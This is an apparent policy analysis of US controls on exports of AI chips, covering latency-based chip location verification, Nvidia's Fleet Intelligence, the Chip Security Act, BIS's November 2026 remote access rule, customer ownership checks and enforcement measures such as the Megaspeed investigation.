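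It also approves companies rather than sites. The address column for G42 and Core42 contains only the word "reserved". One approved company can transfer chips to another within the UAE without a licence, so a server missing from one data centre may be lawfully in another. To show diversion, the officer would have to look for the server at all the approved companies' sites in the country, and BIS would need a combined list of those sites.

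The approvals of G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If the companies have not become US companies by then, they will have to apply to keep their status, and BIS could ask for serial numbers, a list of sites and consent to short-notice visits before agreeing.

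## Checking a chip's location without a visit

An inspection shows where a chip was on one day. Location verification, which uses technical methods to confirm roughly where a chip is, could repeat the check every week at thousands of sites. The leading proposal is to measure how long a chip takes to respond to a message over the internet. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) described an early version for AI chips and found the method much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fool.

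### How the check works

The method needs a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, and a chip with its own secret key. Advanced AI chips already have such keys. One check has five steps:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a challenge, a random number that it has never used before, and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
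3. The server stops the timer when the reply arrives.
4. The server compares the signature with the chip designer's records. A valid signature shows that the reply came from that chip's key, and the new number shows that nobody recorded the reply earlier.
5. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The signature and the timer are useful only together. A smuggler could move a chip from Malaysia to Shenzhen and leave an ordinary computer in Malaysia to respond in its place. That computer could not sign the number without the chip's key. It could forward the number to Shenzhen and send back the chip's signed reply, but the extra distance would lengthen the delay.

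### What the delay proves

The signal has to travel to the chip and back, so:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond (ms), so a chip can be at most 100 km away for each millisecond of round-trip time. If a chip answers a server in Singapore in 4 ms, it is within about 400 km. Hainan, an island in the far south of China, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take almost 20 ms, so the 4 ms reply rules out mainland China. But it does not show which country the chip is in, because Kuala Lumpur is only about 315 km from Singapore and parts of Indonesia are closer.

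Radio links and some newer cables carry signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. A cautious analyst would use that speed, which raises the distance limit to 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time. The last column of the table uses this higher limit.

| Fastest valid reply | Limit in fibre | Limit at the speed of light | What a reply to a Singapore server rules out |
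|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km | Kuala Lumpur and anywhere farther away |
| 4 ms | 400 km | 600 km | Jakarta and mainland China |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | Mainland China, but not Jakarta |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Shanghai and Beijing, but not Shenzhen |

A long delay proves little about how far away a chip is. Cables rarely run straight, busy routers hold messages up, and the chip needs time to sign. A chip in the next building might take 30 ms to answer when the network is busy, so the server should send many challenges and use the fastest valid reply. BIS could subtract the signing time to get a tighter limit on the distance, but if the chip signs faster than BIS assumes, that limit will be too low.

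A second server can narrow the area. If the same chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur in 1 ms, it cannot be in Singapore. The method is less good at distinguishing Singapore from Johor, the Malaysian state across the water, where companies have built many data centres. Some are so close to Singapore that reply times differ by only a fraction of a millisecond, which delays in ordinary network equipment can easily hide. This matters little for detecting diversion to China. To confirm that a chip is in Taipei and not on the Chinese mainland, less than 200 km away, the server would have to be near the chip and receive a reply in about 1 ms.

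Analysts can also combine the delays from several servers to estimate the chip's most likely position, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes. The estimate helps them decide where to look, but it is weaker evidence for a penalty than the upper limit on distance. Congestion or an operator who deliberately delays replies can shift the estimate, but cannot make the upper limit too small.

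### Leaked keys, silent chips and older chips

If someone extracts a chip's key, an ordinary computer in Malaysia can respond to location checks in place of a chip in China. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, add that an attacker who controlled a landmark server could falsify the timings, and that unusually fast private links could make a chip seem closer than it is. They suggest putting more servers near high-risk places and keeping a registry of where each chip should be. Using the speed of light to calculate a chip's maximum possible distance would also account for fast links, but the result would be less precise.

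A chip can reply only when it has power and a network connection, so this method cannot check one in a lorry or a warehouse. If servers went to China as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, location checks would have shown only that the chips never came online, without giving a foreign address to investigate. Some honest operators also keep their servers off the internet for security. The system's value therefore depends heavily on what BIS does about chips that do not reply.

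Older chips may need new firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip, and some may have no secure place to store a key. Researchers have built a basic prototype for the Nvidia H100, and Nvidia's own location checks were reportedly due to start with its newer Blackwell chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that this kind of tracking was two to four years away, and doubted that the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware was secure enough. Avellar and Grunewald think companies could introduce delay-based checks in about a year. Since a prototype exists and Nvidia is already working on a product, a basic system within a year seems realistic, though one that could resist a well-funded government would probably take longer.

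Even a perfectly accurate location check cannot show who owns or uses a chip, so the Spanish company that rented its servers to a developer in Shenzhen would pass.

### Other ways to check from a distance

Satellite positioning can locate a device to within metres, but the signals often cannot get through a data centre's walls, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* adds that they are too easy to fake. A tamper-evident tag usually helps only when someone inspects it in person, and it stays on the case if a technician removes the chips.

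Operator telemetry is the data that servers continuously send about themselves, such as temperature, power use and network address. It is cheap to collect, and a sudden change could show that a server has moved. But the operator controls the servers and could alter the data.

Machines could also check that the machines around them are still there. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* says that anyone moving one system would then have to move the whole group. The check would reveal the theft of a few servers, but a smuggler who diverted an entire shipment could keep the group together.

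Two of Avellar and Grunewald's proposals need no network connection to the chips. In a video walkthrough, staff carry a camera through the site while an auditor tells them where to go and what to open. The auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as to hold up a code, because AI can now generate convincing live video. In a random return request, BIS names a chip by serial number and gives its owner 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. An owner whose chips were in China would struggle to meet that deadline.

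Avellar and Grunewald argue that returns would be a small burden. They cite a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre, in which about 0.45 per cent needed replacing each year. The burden may be larger than this suggests, since removing one working chip usually means shutting down a server with eight. Embassies would also need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake.

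*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, rates delay-based checks above video and mail-in inspections. It recommends combining delay-based checks with physical inspections. Mail-in inspections still seem useful as a backup, because they work on chips that cannot or do not respond to delay-based checks.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced a free monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. According to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), it shows operators where their chips are, monitors the chips' health and uses cryptography to check their integrity. It estimates location from server telemetry and communication delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

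On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, and the tool lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the millions it has sold. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers in the region were also joining a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

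This is the closest thing to a large trial of location checks, and it could give BIS useful data quickly. Its main gap is probably buyers that Nvidia does not know about. A shell company that gets servers through two resellers has no partner status to lose and can leave the software off.

Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, because it could lose customers if it finds diversion. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed servers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), a commentary first published in Fortune, cites both statements. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers that check chips' locations.

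BIS does not appear to have announced its own trial of location checks, and it has no general rule requiring them. The closest requirements are in its rules for approved foreign data centres. Avellar and Grunewald note that these require inventory logs and a report every six months, but BIS is still relying on the operator's own records.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require BIS to go further. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer abroad. The mechanism would have to enable "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone to a destination of concern, using techniques feasible when the Act passes.

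According to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the broad definition includes software, firmware, hardware and physical security, and one listed option is periodic audits at the approved site. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that company attestations are another option. The Act could therefore take effect without any chip responding to a landmark server. If the department accepted attestations alone, the Act would add little to the paperwork that smugglers already falsify.

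Commentators also disagree about who would choose the method. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* presents this as the companies' decision, though the department could require a second mechanism. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, reads the text as leaving the choice to the department. The regulations would have to settle this, because companies will tend to pick the cheapest method if they can choose. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random.

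According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), the Act is now part of the annual defence bill released on 8 December, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Faisal (2026) explains in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the bill also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

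Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could vote on the defence bill within days. As of 9 December, neither chamber had passed it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act's chances look good. Negotiators may have changed the Act's terms since March, so anyone preparing to comply should work from the defence bill's wording.

### The dispute over built-in checks

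Supporters see location checks as a cheap way to cover far more chips than officers could visit. In 2024 IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million for firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. Neither estimate includes the cost of the officers who would follow up alerts. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

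Location checks could also deter smuggling. Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher, told Marketplace (2025) that trackers might make smugglers less likely to try. That seems plausible for brokers who resell chips, because a chip that might reveal its location is worth less to their buyers. Location checks are less likely to deter a state-backed buyer that can keep its chips offline.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the Act, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him they could do the tracking, though never in writing. Nvidia's decision two weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that basic checks are impossible, but it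 does not prove that they would withstand a determined attack.

A broader objection, published in Tech Policy Press in 2025, is that real-time tracking of chips is not feasible at scale because they sit inside servers in complicated, often opaque facilities. This objection applies more to finding a chip's exact rack than to ruling out a country. A delay-based check doesn't require knowing the building's layout, though BIS would still need to know where the chip was supposed to be.

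Chip makers and foreign buyers also worry about hidden controls. In August 2025 Nvidia said its chips should have no backdoors or kill switches (features that let someone disable them remotely), because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). A location check can be much more limited, and it doesn't need the ability to turn the chip off. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, it also would not reveal a chip's exact position or expose the data on it.

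Supporters of the Chip Security Act sometimes overstate its protection against kill switches. *The Chip Security Act*, by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, says the Act "explicitly forbids" them. The clause it quotes only bars reading the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a set area.) Under that clause, a company could still add a kill switch voluntarily. A ban would reassure foreign buyers more.

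Any new networked software can contain flaws, and whoever runs the landmark servers will learn how many chips customers have and when the chips are offline. Publishing the software's source code would let buyers look for hidden functions, and an independent operator could keep the records from Nvidia's sales staff. Some buyers would still distrust a system that American law required.

China is the least likely to be reassured. Its officials have warned Nvidia about tracking features and "potential backdoors", according to a news report carried by Vietnam Star. They could respond to a tracking mandate by telling Chinese companies to avoid American chips, including the H200s that BIS now considers licensing. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at UCLA, told Marketplace that a mandate could backfire if the aim was to keep America ahead in AI. However, Marketplace also cites a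 Financial Times report that at least $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips were on China's black market. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of the sales that would be lost to a mandate, so it is hard to say whether they would outweigh the diversion it prevented.

Honest buyers in other countries may care more about delays. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that new US rules risked "vilifying an entire region", but said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. BIS could provide that incentive by processing applications faster for sites that agree to regular checks.

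### What BIS would need

Chip makers could write the firmware and pay for landmark servers, and a certified third party could run the servers, so BIS would not have to build the whole system. But BIS would need engineers to set the technical standards, test whether someone could fake a reply, and explain the results to investigators and courts. The servers would also have to be close enough to the data centres being checked. A server in Singapore can show that a chip in Kuala Lumpur is not in China, but it would be too far from a chip in Frankfurt to give a useful result.

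Somebody also has to know where each chip should be. CSET recommends making one body, such as BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party, responsible for this even after a chip changes hands. Otherwise, a second owner unaware of the requirement could let the checks lapse without anyone noticing.

BIS should decide in advance what each result means. The table suggests a starting point.

| Result | Possible explanations | Next step |
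|---|---|---|
| Valid signature, fast reply | The chip is in the expected area | Record the date and the distance limit |
| Valid signature, slow reply | Congestion, an indirect cable route or a move | Repeat at other hours and from other servers |
| Valid signature, fast reply to a server in another country | A lawful transfer, an outdated record or diversion | Ask for transfer papers and consider a visit |
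| Invalid signature | A fault, a replaced part or tampering | Ask the designer to check the key, then inspect |
| No reply | Storage, repair, an offline site or diversion | Ask the owner, then request a return or inspect |

Chips that fail to respond would probably create the most work. Suppose the system covered 500,000 chips abroad, and 0.1 per cent of them failed to respond in any week for innocent reasons. BIS would receive 500 alerts a week, or 26,000 a year, compared with the 1,840 end-use checks of all kinds it made in 2025. Grouping alerts by site would greatly reduce this work, because a power cut that stops 400 chips from responding is one event. Operators could also report planned shutdowns, and owners of offline sites could accept more frequent inspections instead of remote checks.

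If nothing happened when a chip failed to respond, a smuggler could defeat the system by unplugging a cable, so BIS would need to set a deadline for owners to account for these chips. It might give an owner 14 days to explain, ask for a few chips back if the explanation was weak, and send an officer if they did not arrive.

CSET suggests letting companies try different methods first, and BIS could then require the best ones. For the trial to be useful, BIS should inspect some of the sites that pass as well as those that fail. It should also record how many alerts had innocent causes and how many officer days each alert took.

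## Checking who uses the chips remotely

A developer in Shenzhen can train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia by uploading its data, starting the training run remotely and downloading the finished model weeks later. As with the Spanish data centre described earlier, neither an inspection nor a location check would show anything wrong. Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy a chip could easily get around the controls by renting time on one, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains.

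Renting chips remotely seems to be common. Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese firms dominate the market for rented computing power in south-east Asia. But when BIS announced its new rule, it did not say how much computing power restricted users were renting, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

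### From the data centre owner to the final user

Several companies may stand between a chip and the person using it. The table shows a typical chain.

| Company | What it supplies | What it usually knows about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre owner | Building, power and cooling | The name of the tenant |
| Server owner, such as a leasing firm | The chips | The name of the cloud company that pays the lease |
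| Cloud company | Access to the chips over a network | The account holder, the bills and the hours used |
| Reseller | Computing time bought in bulk | The names of its own customers |
| Final user | Data and programs | What the chips are doing, and for whom |

A cloud company can see that an account has kept 800 chips busy for a month, but usually not what the chips are computing. If the account belongs to a reseller, the company may not know whose work it is either. BIS would find it much easier to check a cloud company that owns its building and servers and rents directly to users, because that company's records would cover everything from the building to the user.

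The cloud company may itself be Chinese. When BIS restated the headquarters test in May 2026, it did not require data centres to stop using the chips they already had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

### What the rule of 19 November requires

The remote access rule came out while US officials were examining Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China (Tang, 2026, *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*). BIS issued the rule, but the Treasury Department wrote it with the National Security Council, which advises the President (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had never seen that happen with a BIS rule (Stan, 2026, *US curbs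 China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). BIS staff will now have to explain and enforce a rule they did not write.

A new section of the EAR, 744.24, contains the main requirement. A supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The rule applies to data centres "wherever located", so it covers a site in Portugal with a Chinese customer, although CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes the restrictions as covering data centres in arms-embargoed countries.

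The requirement also applies after delivery. If a data centre receives chips lawfully and later starts supplying significant computing power to a Chinese company, the data centre's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, needs a licence. Morrison Foerster point out that this applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale. Companies also cannot rely on the *de minimis* exemption for foreign goods with little US content, because the rule covers controlled chips inside foreign-made servers.

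Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence "or face future export restrictions". The Bureau of Industry and Security text requires them to obtain the licence by then, not just apply for it, so an operator that applied in December and had no answer by the deadline would have to cut off its customers or risk those restrictions. Some shipments already in transit when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day allowance, which ends on 21 December according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

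BIS will review applications case by case. This is milder than its 2023 policy for chip shipments, which was to refuse licences by default for all 22 arms-embargoed countries and Macau, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that people see online, need no licence under the new section because BIS reasons that they pose less of a threat to national security. The exemption will be hard to police, because a social media company can switch the same chips from ranking videos to training a language model within a day. An operator that relies on the exemption would be wise to keep the exempt work on separate servers and log what runs there.

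Chip factories and packaging companies already had to presume that advanced logic chips were controlled data centre chips. The rule also gives them fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the chip's designer is in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence.

### What counts as "significant" and "knowledge"

Computing power counts as significant above 12 million TPP, which is equivalent to 758 Nvidia H200s at about 15,800 TPP each. Nvidia's newer B200 is more than twice as powerful, so 334 are enough. Garcia Herrero thinks the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre, which seems right for sites built to train models.

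It is less clear whose use counts towards the total. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes the limit as applying to computing power supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". A data centre that rents 400 H200s to each of two unrelated Chinese customers exceeds the limit only if BIS counts both customers' use together. Morrison Foerster advises companies to use their comments on the rule to raise how BIS adds up computing power. Until BIS clarifies this, a cautious operator should count all such customers' use together, across all its linked sites.

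The threshold also measures how much computing power a customer has at one time, not how much it uses in total. A customer that rented 700 H200s for a year could use about 6.1 million chip-hours while staying below the threshold. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours, on chips of similar speed, to train its V3 model in 2024. A customer could also rent 700 chips from each of five unrelated operators, none of which would know about the others. BIS could detect this only by comparing customer records from several companies.

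Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, and BIS can infer it when a company deliberately ignores or avoids the facts. A supplier is judged on what it knew at the time of the transaction. An exporter that asked sensible questions in January should be safe if the data centre takes on a Chinese customer in June, though the data centre would then need a licence. If it had asked nothing, the exporter would be in a much weaker position. Under the rule, exporters, data centres and foreign foundries are expected to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

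### Licences for five more countries

The rule's separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who will use the chips. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

The exemption for US-headquartered companies covers only the country requirement. An American-owned data centre in Malaysia that rented 1,000 H200s to a Chinese company would still need a licence under section 744.24. The exemption also depends on reports, which Stan says are monthly, but reports of shipments would not reveal the Chinese customer, so BIS would have to ask about customers separately.

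### A Singapore customer with a Chinese parent

Suppose that a Malaysian company runs a data centre in Johor. In March 2027 an invented customer, Kestrel Compute, asks to rent 1,200 H200s. Kestrel has an office in Singapore, a Singapore bank account and a local director. The operator could check it as follows:

1. **Find the shareholders.** Singapore's company register shows that a Cayman Islands company owns all of Kestrel. The operator cannot look up that company's shareholders publicly, so it asks Kestrel for an ownership chart and audited accounts.
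2. **Find the ultimate parent.** The accounts name a group in Hangzhou, which owns 80 per cent of the Cayman company. Kestrel's ultimate parent is therefore Chinese, and its Singapore address makes no difference.
3. **Calculate the computing power.** 1,200 × 15,800 is about 19 million TPP, well above 12 million.
4. **Check the use.** Kestrel wants to train a language model, so the exemption for recommender systems doesn't apply.

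The operator needs a licence before it gives Kestrel access. If Kestrel cut its request to 700 chips, the total would be about 11.1 million TPP and the operator might not need one. But if the operator already rented 100 H200s to another Chinese-owned company, the two rentals would total about 12.6 million TPP.

The answer would be less obvious if the Hangzhou group owned only 30 per cent of Kestrel and a Singaporean founder owned the rest. Kestrel would probably not have a Chinese parent, but the operator should still check whether the group controlled it in another way, such as through a loan or the right to appoint directors. If a company refuses to provide an ownership chart, the operator has a good reason to turn it down.

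### How BIS could check the customers

BIS could start with the contracts, which should specify the customer, the number of chips, the length of the rental and whether the customer may resell. A contract with a reseller should require it to identify its own customers and pass on their details if BIS asks. BIS has already used this approach for H200 sales to China. The Federal Register text requires the buyer to screen for unauthorised remote users.

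Bills and usage logs are harder to falsify consistently, because they have to agree with each other. The site with 4,000 H200s can supply 2.88 million chip-hours in a 30-day month (4,000 chips × 720 hours). If customers' bills account for 2.1 million and the operator says that chips were idle or under repair for 300,000, then 480,000 are missing, equivalent to about 667 chips running all month for an unrecorded customer. Electricity meter readings can help show whether the chips reported as idle really were. Monthly totals can hide short peaks, so BIS would also need hourly logs to see whether a customer had crossed the threshold.

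Login addresses are weaker evidence of who is using the chips. A user in Shenzhen can make a connection appear to come from Singapore, and a login from Shenzhen may come from a Spanish firm's employee on a business trip. The rule depends on where a company is headquartered, so BIS should treat a suspicious address as a reason to examine the company's ownership, not as proof of a violation.

During a site visit, an officer could choose ten large accounts from the billing system and ask for the contract, ownership papers and payment records for each. If a company in Hangzhou pays a small Singapore start-up's bill every month, the provider should explain why. The officer could also ask the sales staff which customers they had turned away and why, because a provider that has never refused anyone may not be checking its customers carefully.

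An independent auditor could do much of this checking each year. BIS should choose or at least approve the auditor, and repeat some audits itself, because an auditor who depends on the cloud company for work has a reason to overlook violations. Outside the United States, BIS would usually need the company's consent to inspect its records. It could make access to customer records a licence condition, but that would not reach operators that never apply for a licence.

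### The added work for BIS

BIS's announcement of the rule mentions neither staff nor money, and a regulation cannot appropriate funds. The 2027 budget request was already before Congress when the rule appeared, so BIS will have to begin the work with its current staff.

How many people it needs depends mainly on how many companies apply. The figures in the table are invented, but they show the range of possible workloads.

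| Yearly task | Lower case | Higher case |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access applications | 50 at 5 days each: 250 days | 300 at 10 days each: 3,000 days |
| Applications for the five countries | 200 at 2 days each: 400 days | 1,000 at 3 days each: 3,000 days |
| Monthly reports | 240 at a quarter of a day each: 60 days | 1,200 at half a day each: 600 days |
| Site visits that include customer records | 20 at 10 days each: 200 days | 100 at 15 days each: 1,500 days |
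| **Total** | **910 days** | **8,100 days** |

If each person has 200 working days a year for these tasks, the lower case would take about four licensing staff and one inspector, which BIS could probably absorb. The higher case would take 33 licensing staff, about 15 per cent of Export Administration's 218 positions in 2024. It would also take seven or eight inspectors, more than half of the twelve officers BIS had overseas in mid-2025. Reviewers at the Departments of Defense, Energy and State would have extra work too. The work will also be spread unevenly over the year, because every operator with existing Chinese customers needs an answer by the same day in February.

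BIS could narrow this range quickly by publishing the number of applications it receives in the first 90 days and how long each one takes.

### Arguments over the rule

The legal dispute is about whether export law applies to renting out a chip. The 2018 Act covers exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items, and a customer who rents computing time never receives the chip. For more than a decade, BIS told companies that cloud computing fell outside the EAR. According to Wiley Rein, BIS similarly held that foreigners could use software on an American server without this counting as an export, as long as they could not download it.

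BIS calls the new control "a logical extension" of the existing ones. The argument has some force, because the EAR have long restricted what foreign companies may do with controlled items, and a change of use within a country can count as a transfer. The rule seems easiest to defend when a supplier ships new chips to a data centre knowing that it will serve Chinese customers, and harder to defend when the chips arrived years ago and the operator is continuing an existing service. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of past remote access "contestable".

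A court may not settle this question soon. CyberScoop reports that BIS used its powers under the 2018 Act to issue the rule without prior notice and comment. The Act also shields export control rules from most ordinary court challenges, so a court may consider the question only when a company fights a penalty.

The choice of countries is also open to criticism. In July, BIS eased its rules for the United Arab Emirates (UAE), citing the country's military partnership with the United States, its commitment to preventing diversion and its promise to invest in American data centres. Four months later it tightened them for Malaysia and Singapore. BIS's reasons for the UAE decision therefore included diplomacy and investment as well as the risk of diversion. Governments can legitimately weigh all three, but the resulting country list is a poor guide to where inspectors should go. The focus on south-east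 Asia is easier to defend if Garcia Herrero is right about the size of Chinese firms' role there. The remote access requirement applies worldwide, so moving a rental business from Johor to Portugal would not avoid it.

Chinese developers might avoid the new requirement by renting chips in the United States, since it concerns chips in overseas data centres. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reports that the Commerce Department has let Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware in the United States under both Biden and Trump. US agencies can subpoena records more easily from an American operator than from one in Malaysia, but a Chinese developer gets the same computing power from a chip in either country.

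Cloud companies object to the cost. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that had been delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Providers may recover some of that income if delayed contracts resume or other customers rent the same chips. Ownership checks will be a bigger burden for small providers, which often let customers sign up online with little more than a payment card. A provider could limit the burden by asking for ownership papers only when an account reaches, say, 100 chips, but it would then need to watch for one customer with many small accounts.

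Customers also have a reasonable interest in keeping their work private. Lists of who rents how many chips are commercially sensitive, and login records can contain personal data that local law protects. To enforce the threshold, BIS in most cases needs customers' names, owners, chip counts and hours. It does not need to read their files or models, and an officer could examine the detailed logs on site without taking a copy. Checking a claimed exemption for recommender systems would be more intrusive, because the officer would need some evidence of what the chips were doing.

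### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would give controls on remote access a firmer legal basis by adding it to the activities that the 2018 Act lets the Commerce Department control. The House passed the bill by a large bipartisan majority in January 2026, but it does not appear to have become law by early December. Companies should check whether the final annual defence bill includes any of its text.

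Opponents of the November rule can argue that Congress would not need to add this power if BIS already had it. Supporters can reply that legislators often pass laws to remove doubt. Either way, the Act would give future rules a much firmer legal basis and could let the department restrict Chinese customers of data centres in the United States. It would not identify those customers, so BIS would still need ownership papers and usage records from the cloud companies.

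## Turning a suspicion into a case and a penalty

BIS cannot fine anyone just because an officer finds 40 servers missing from a data centre. It also has to show that someone moved the servers or passed them to another user, that doing so required a licence, that nobody had one, and which company was responsible. Much of the proof is in the files of sellers, freight companies and banks. While investigators collect it, more servers may be on their way to the same buyer, so BIS often needs to stop shipments long before it can punish anybody.

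### The measures and the evidence they need

The table lists the main measures, roughly from mildest to most severe. BIS can skip some of them or use several at once.

| Measure | What it takes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Request or subpoena for records | A proper investigation; no proof of a violation | Shows what the seller shipped and what it knew |
| Warning letter | A belief that a violation may have occurred | Puts the company on notice without a penalty |
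| Detention of a shipment | Grounds to suspect an unlawful export | Stops goods that are still in the United States |
| Licence notice to a particular seller | A judgement that certain sales are too risky | Makes that seller apply for a licence |
| Suspension or revocation of a licence | A BIS decision, which needs no advance notice | Stops further shipments under that licence |
| Temporary denial order | Evidence that a violation is imminent | Cuts a company off from US exports for 180 days, with possible renewals |
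| Entity List | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that a party has acted against US security or foreign policy interests or may well do so | Requires licences that BIS usually refuses |
| Civil penalty | Proof that a violation more likely than not took place | A fine, a ban on exporting, or both |
| Prosecution | Proof beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted wilfully | Up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation |

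A licence notice is probably the fastest way to deal with a suspect buyer of AI chips. BIS can send one to Nvidia and the few large server makers without publishing anything, although a reseller that receives no notice can keep selling to that buyer.

In a civil case, BIS normally shows the company its proposed charges and tries to settle. If that fails, an administrative law judge hears the evidence and recommends a decision. The Under Secretary who runs BIS then makes the final decision, which the company can challenge in court. BIS does not have to prove that the company meant to break the rules, though intent affects the size of the fine. The Justice Department decides whether to bring criminal charges. BIS agents can refer a case to it at any stage and usually keep working on the case with the prosecutors.

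If the 40 missing servers cost $300,000 each and their owner sold them in one unlawful deal, the maximum civil penalty would be twice the transaction's value, or $24 million. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that penalties are rising and that pending legislation could raise fines further. Higher fines should make large exporters more careful, but they matter much less to a foreign reseller with no American assets, for which being placed on the Entity List is often the harsher penalty.

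The government generally has five years from an export control violation to bring a civil or criminal case. In 2024 Congress doubled the period for sanctions violations to ten years but did not change the one for export controls. A longer period would help with chips that pass through several owners, because BIS may not learn of a diversion until years later. Congress would also need to extend the five-year rule on keeping export records, or companies could lawfully destroy the evidence before BIS asked for it.

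BIS does not appear to publish how long its cases usually take, and the large ones vary widely. The disk-drive maker Seagate stopped its unlawful sales to Huawei in September 2021 and paid a penalty about a year and a half later, in April 2023. Cadence, which makes chip design software, settled in July 2025 over sales linked to a Chinese military university, roughly four years after those sales ended.

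### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed International, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, rents out computing power. From June 2024 to February 2026 it spent at least $4.8 billion on equipment containing Nvidia technology, according to trade records cited in YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and as of 7 December 2026 the authorities had filed no charges, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026).

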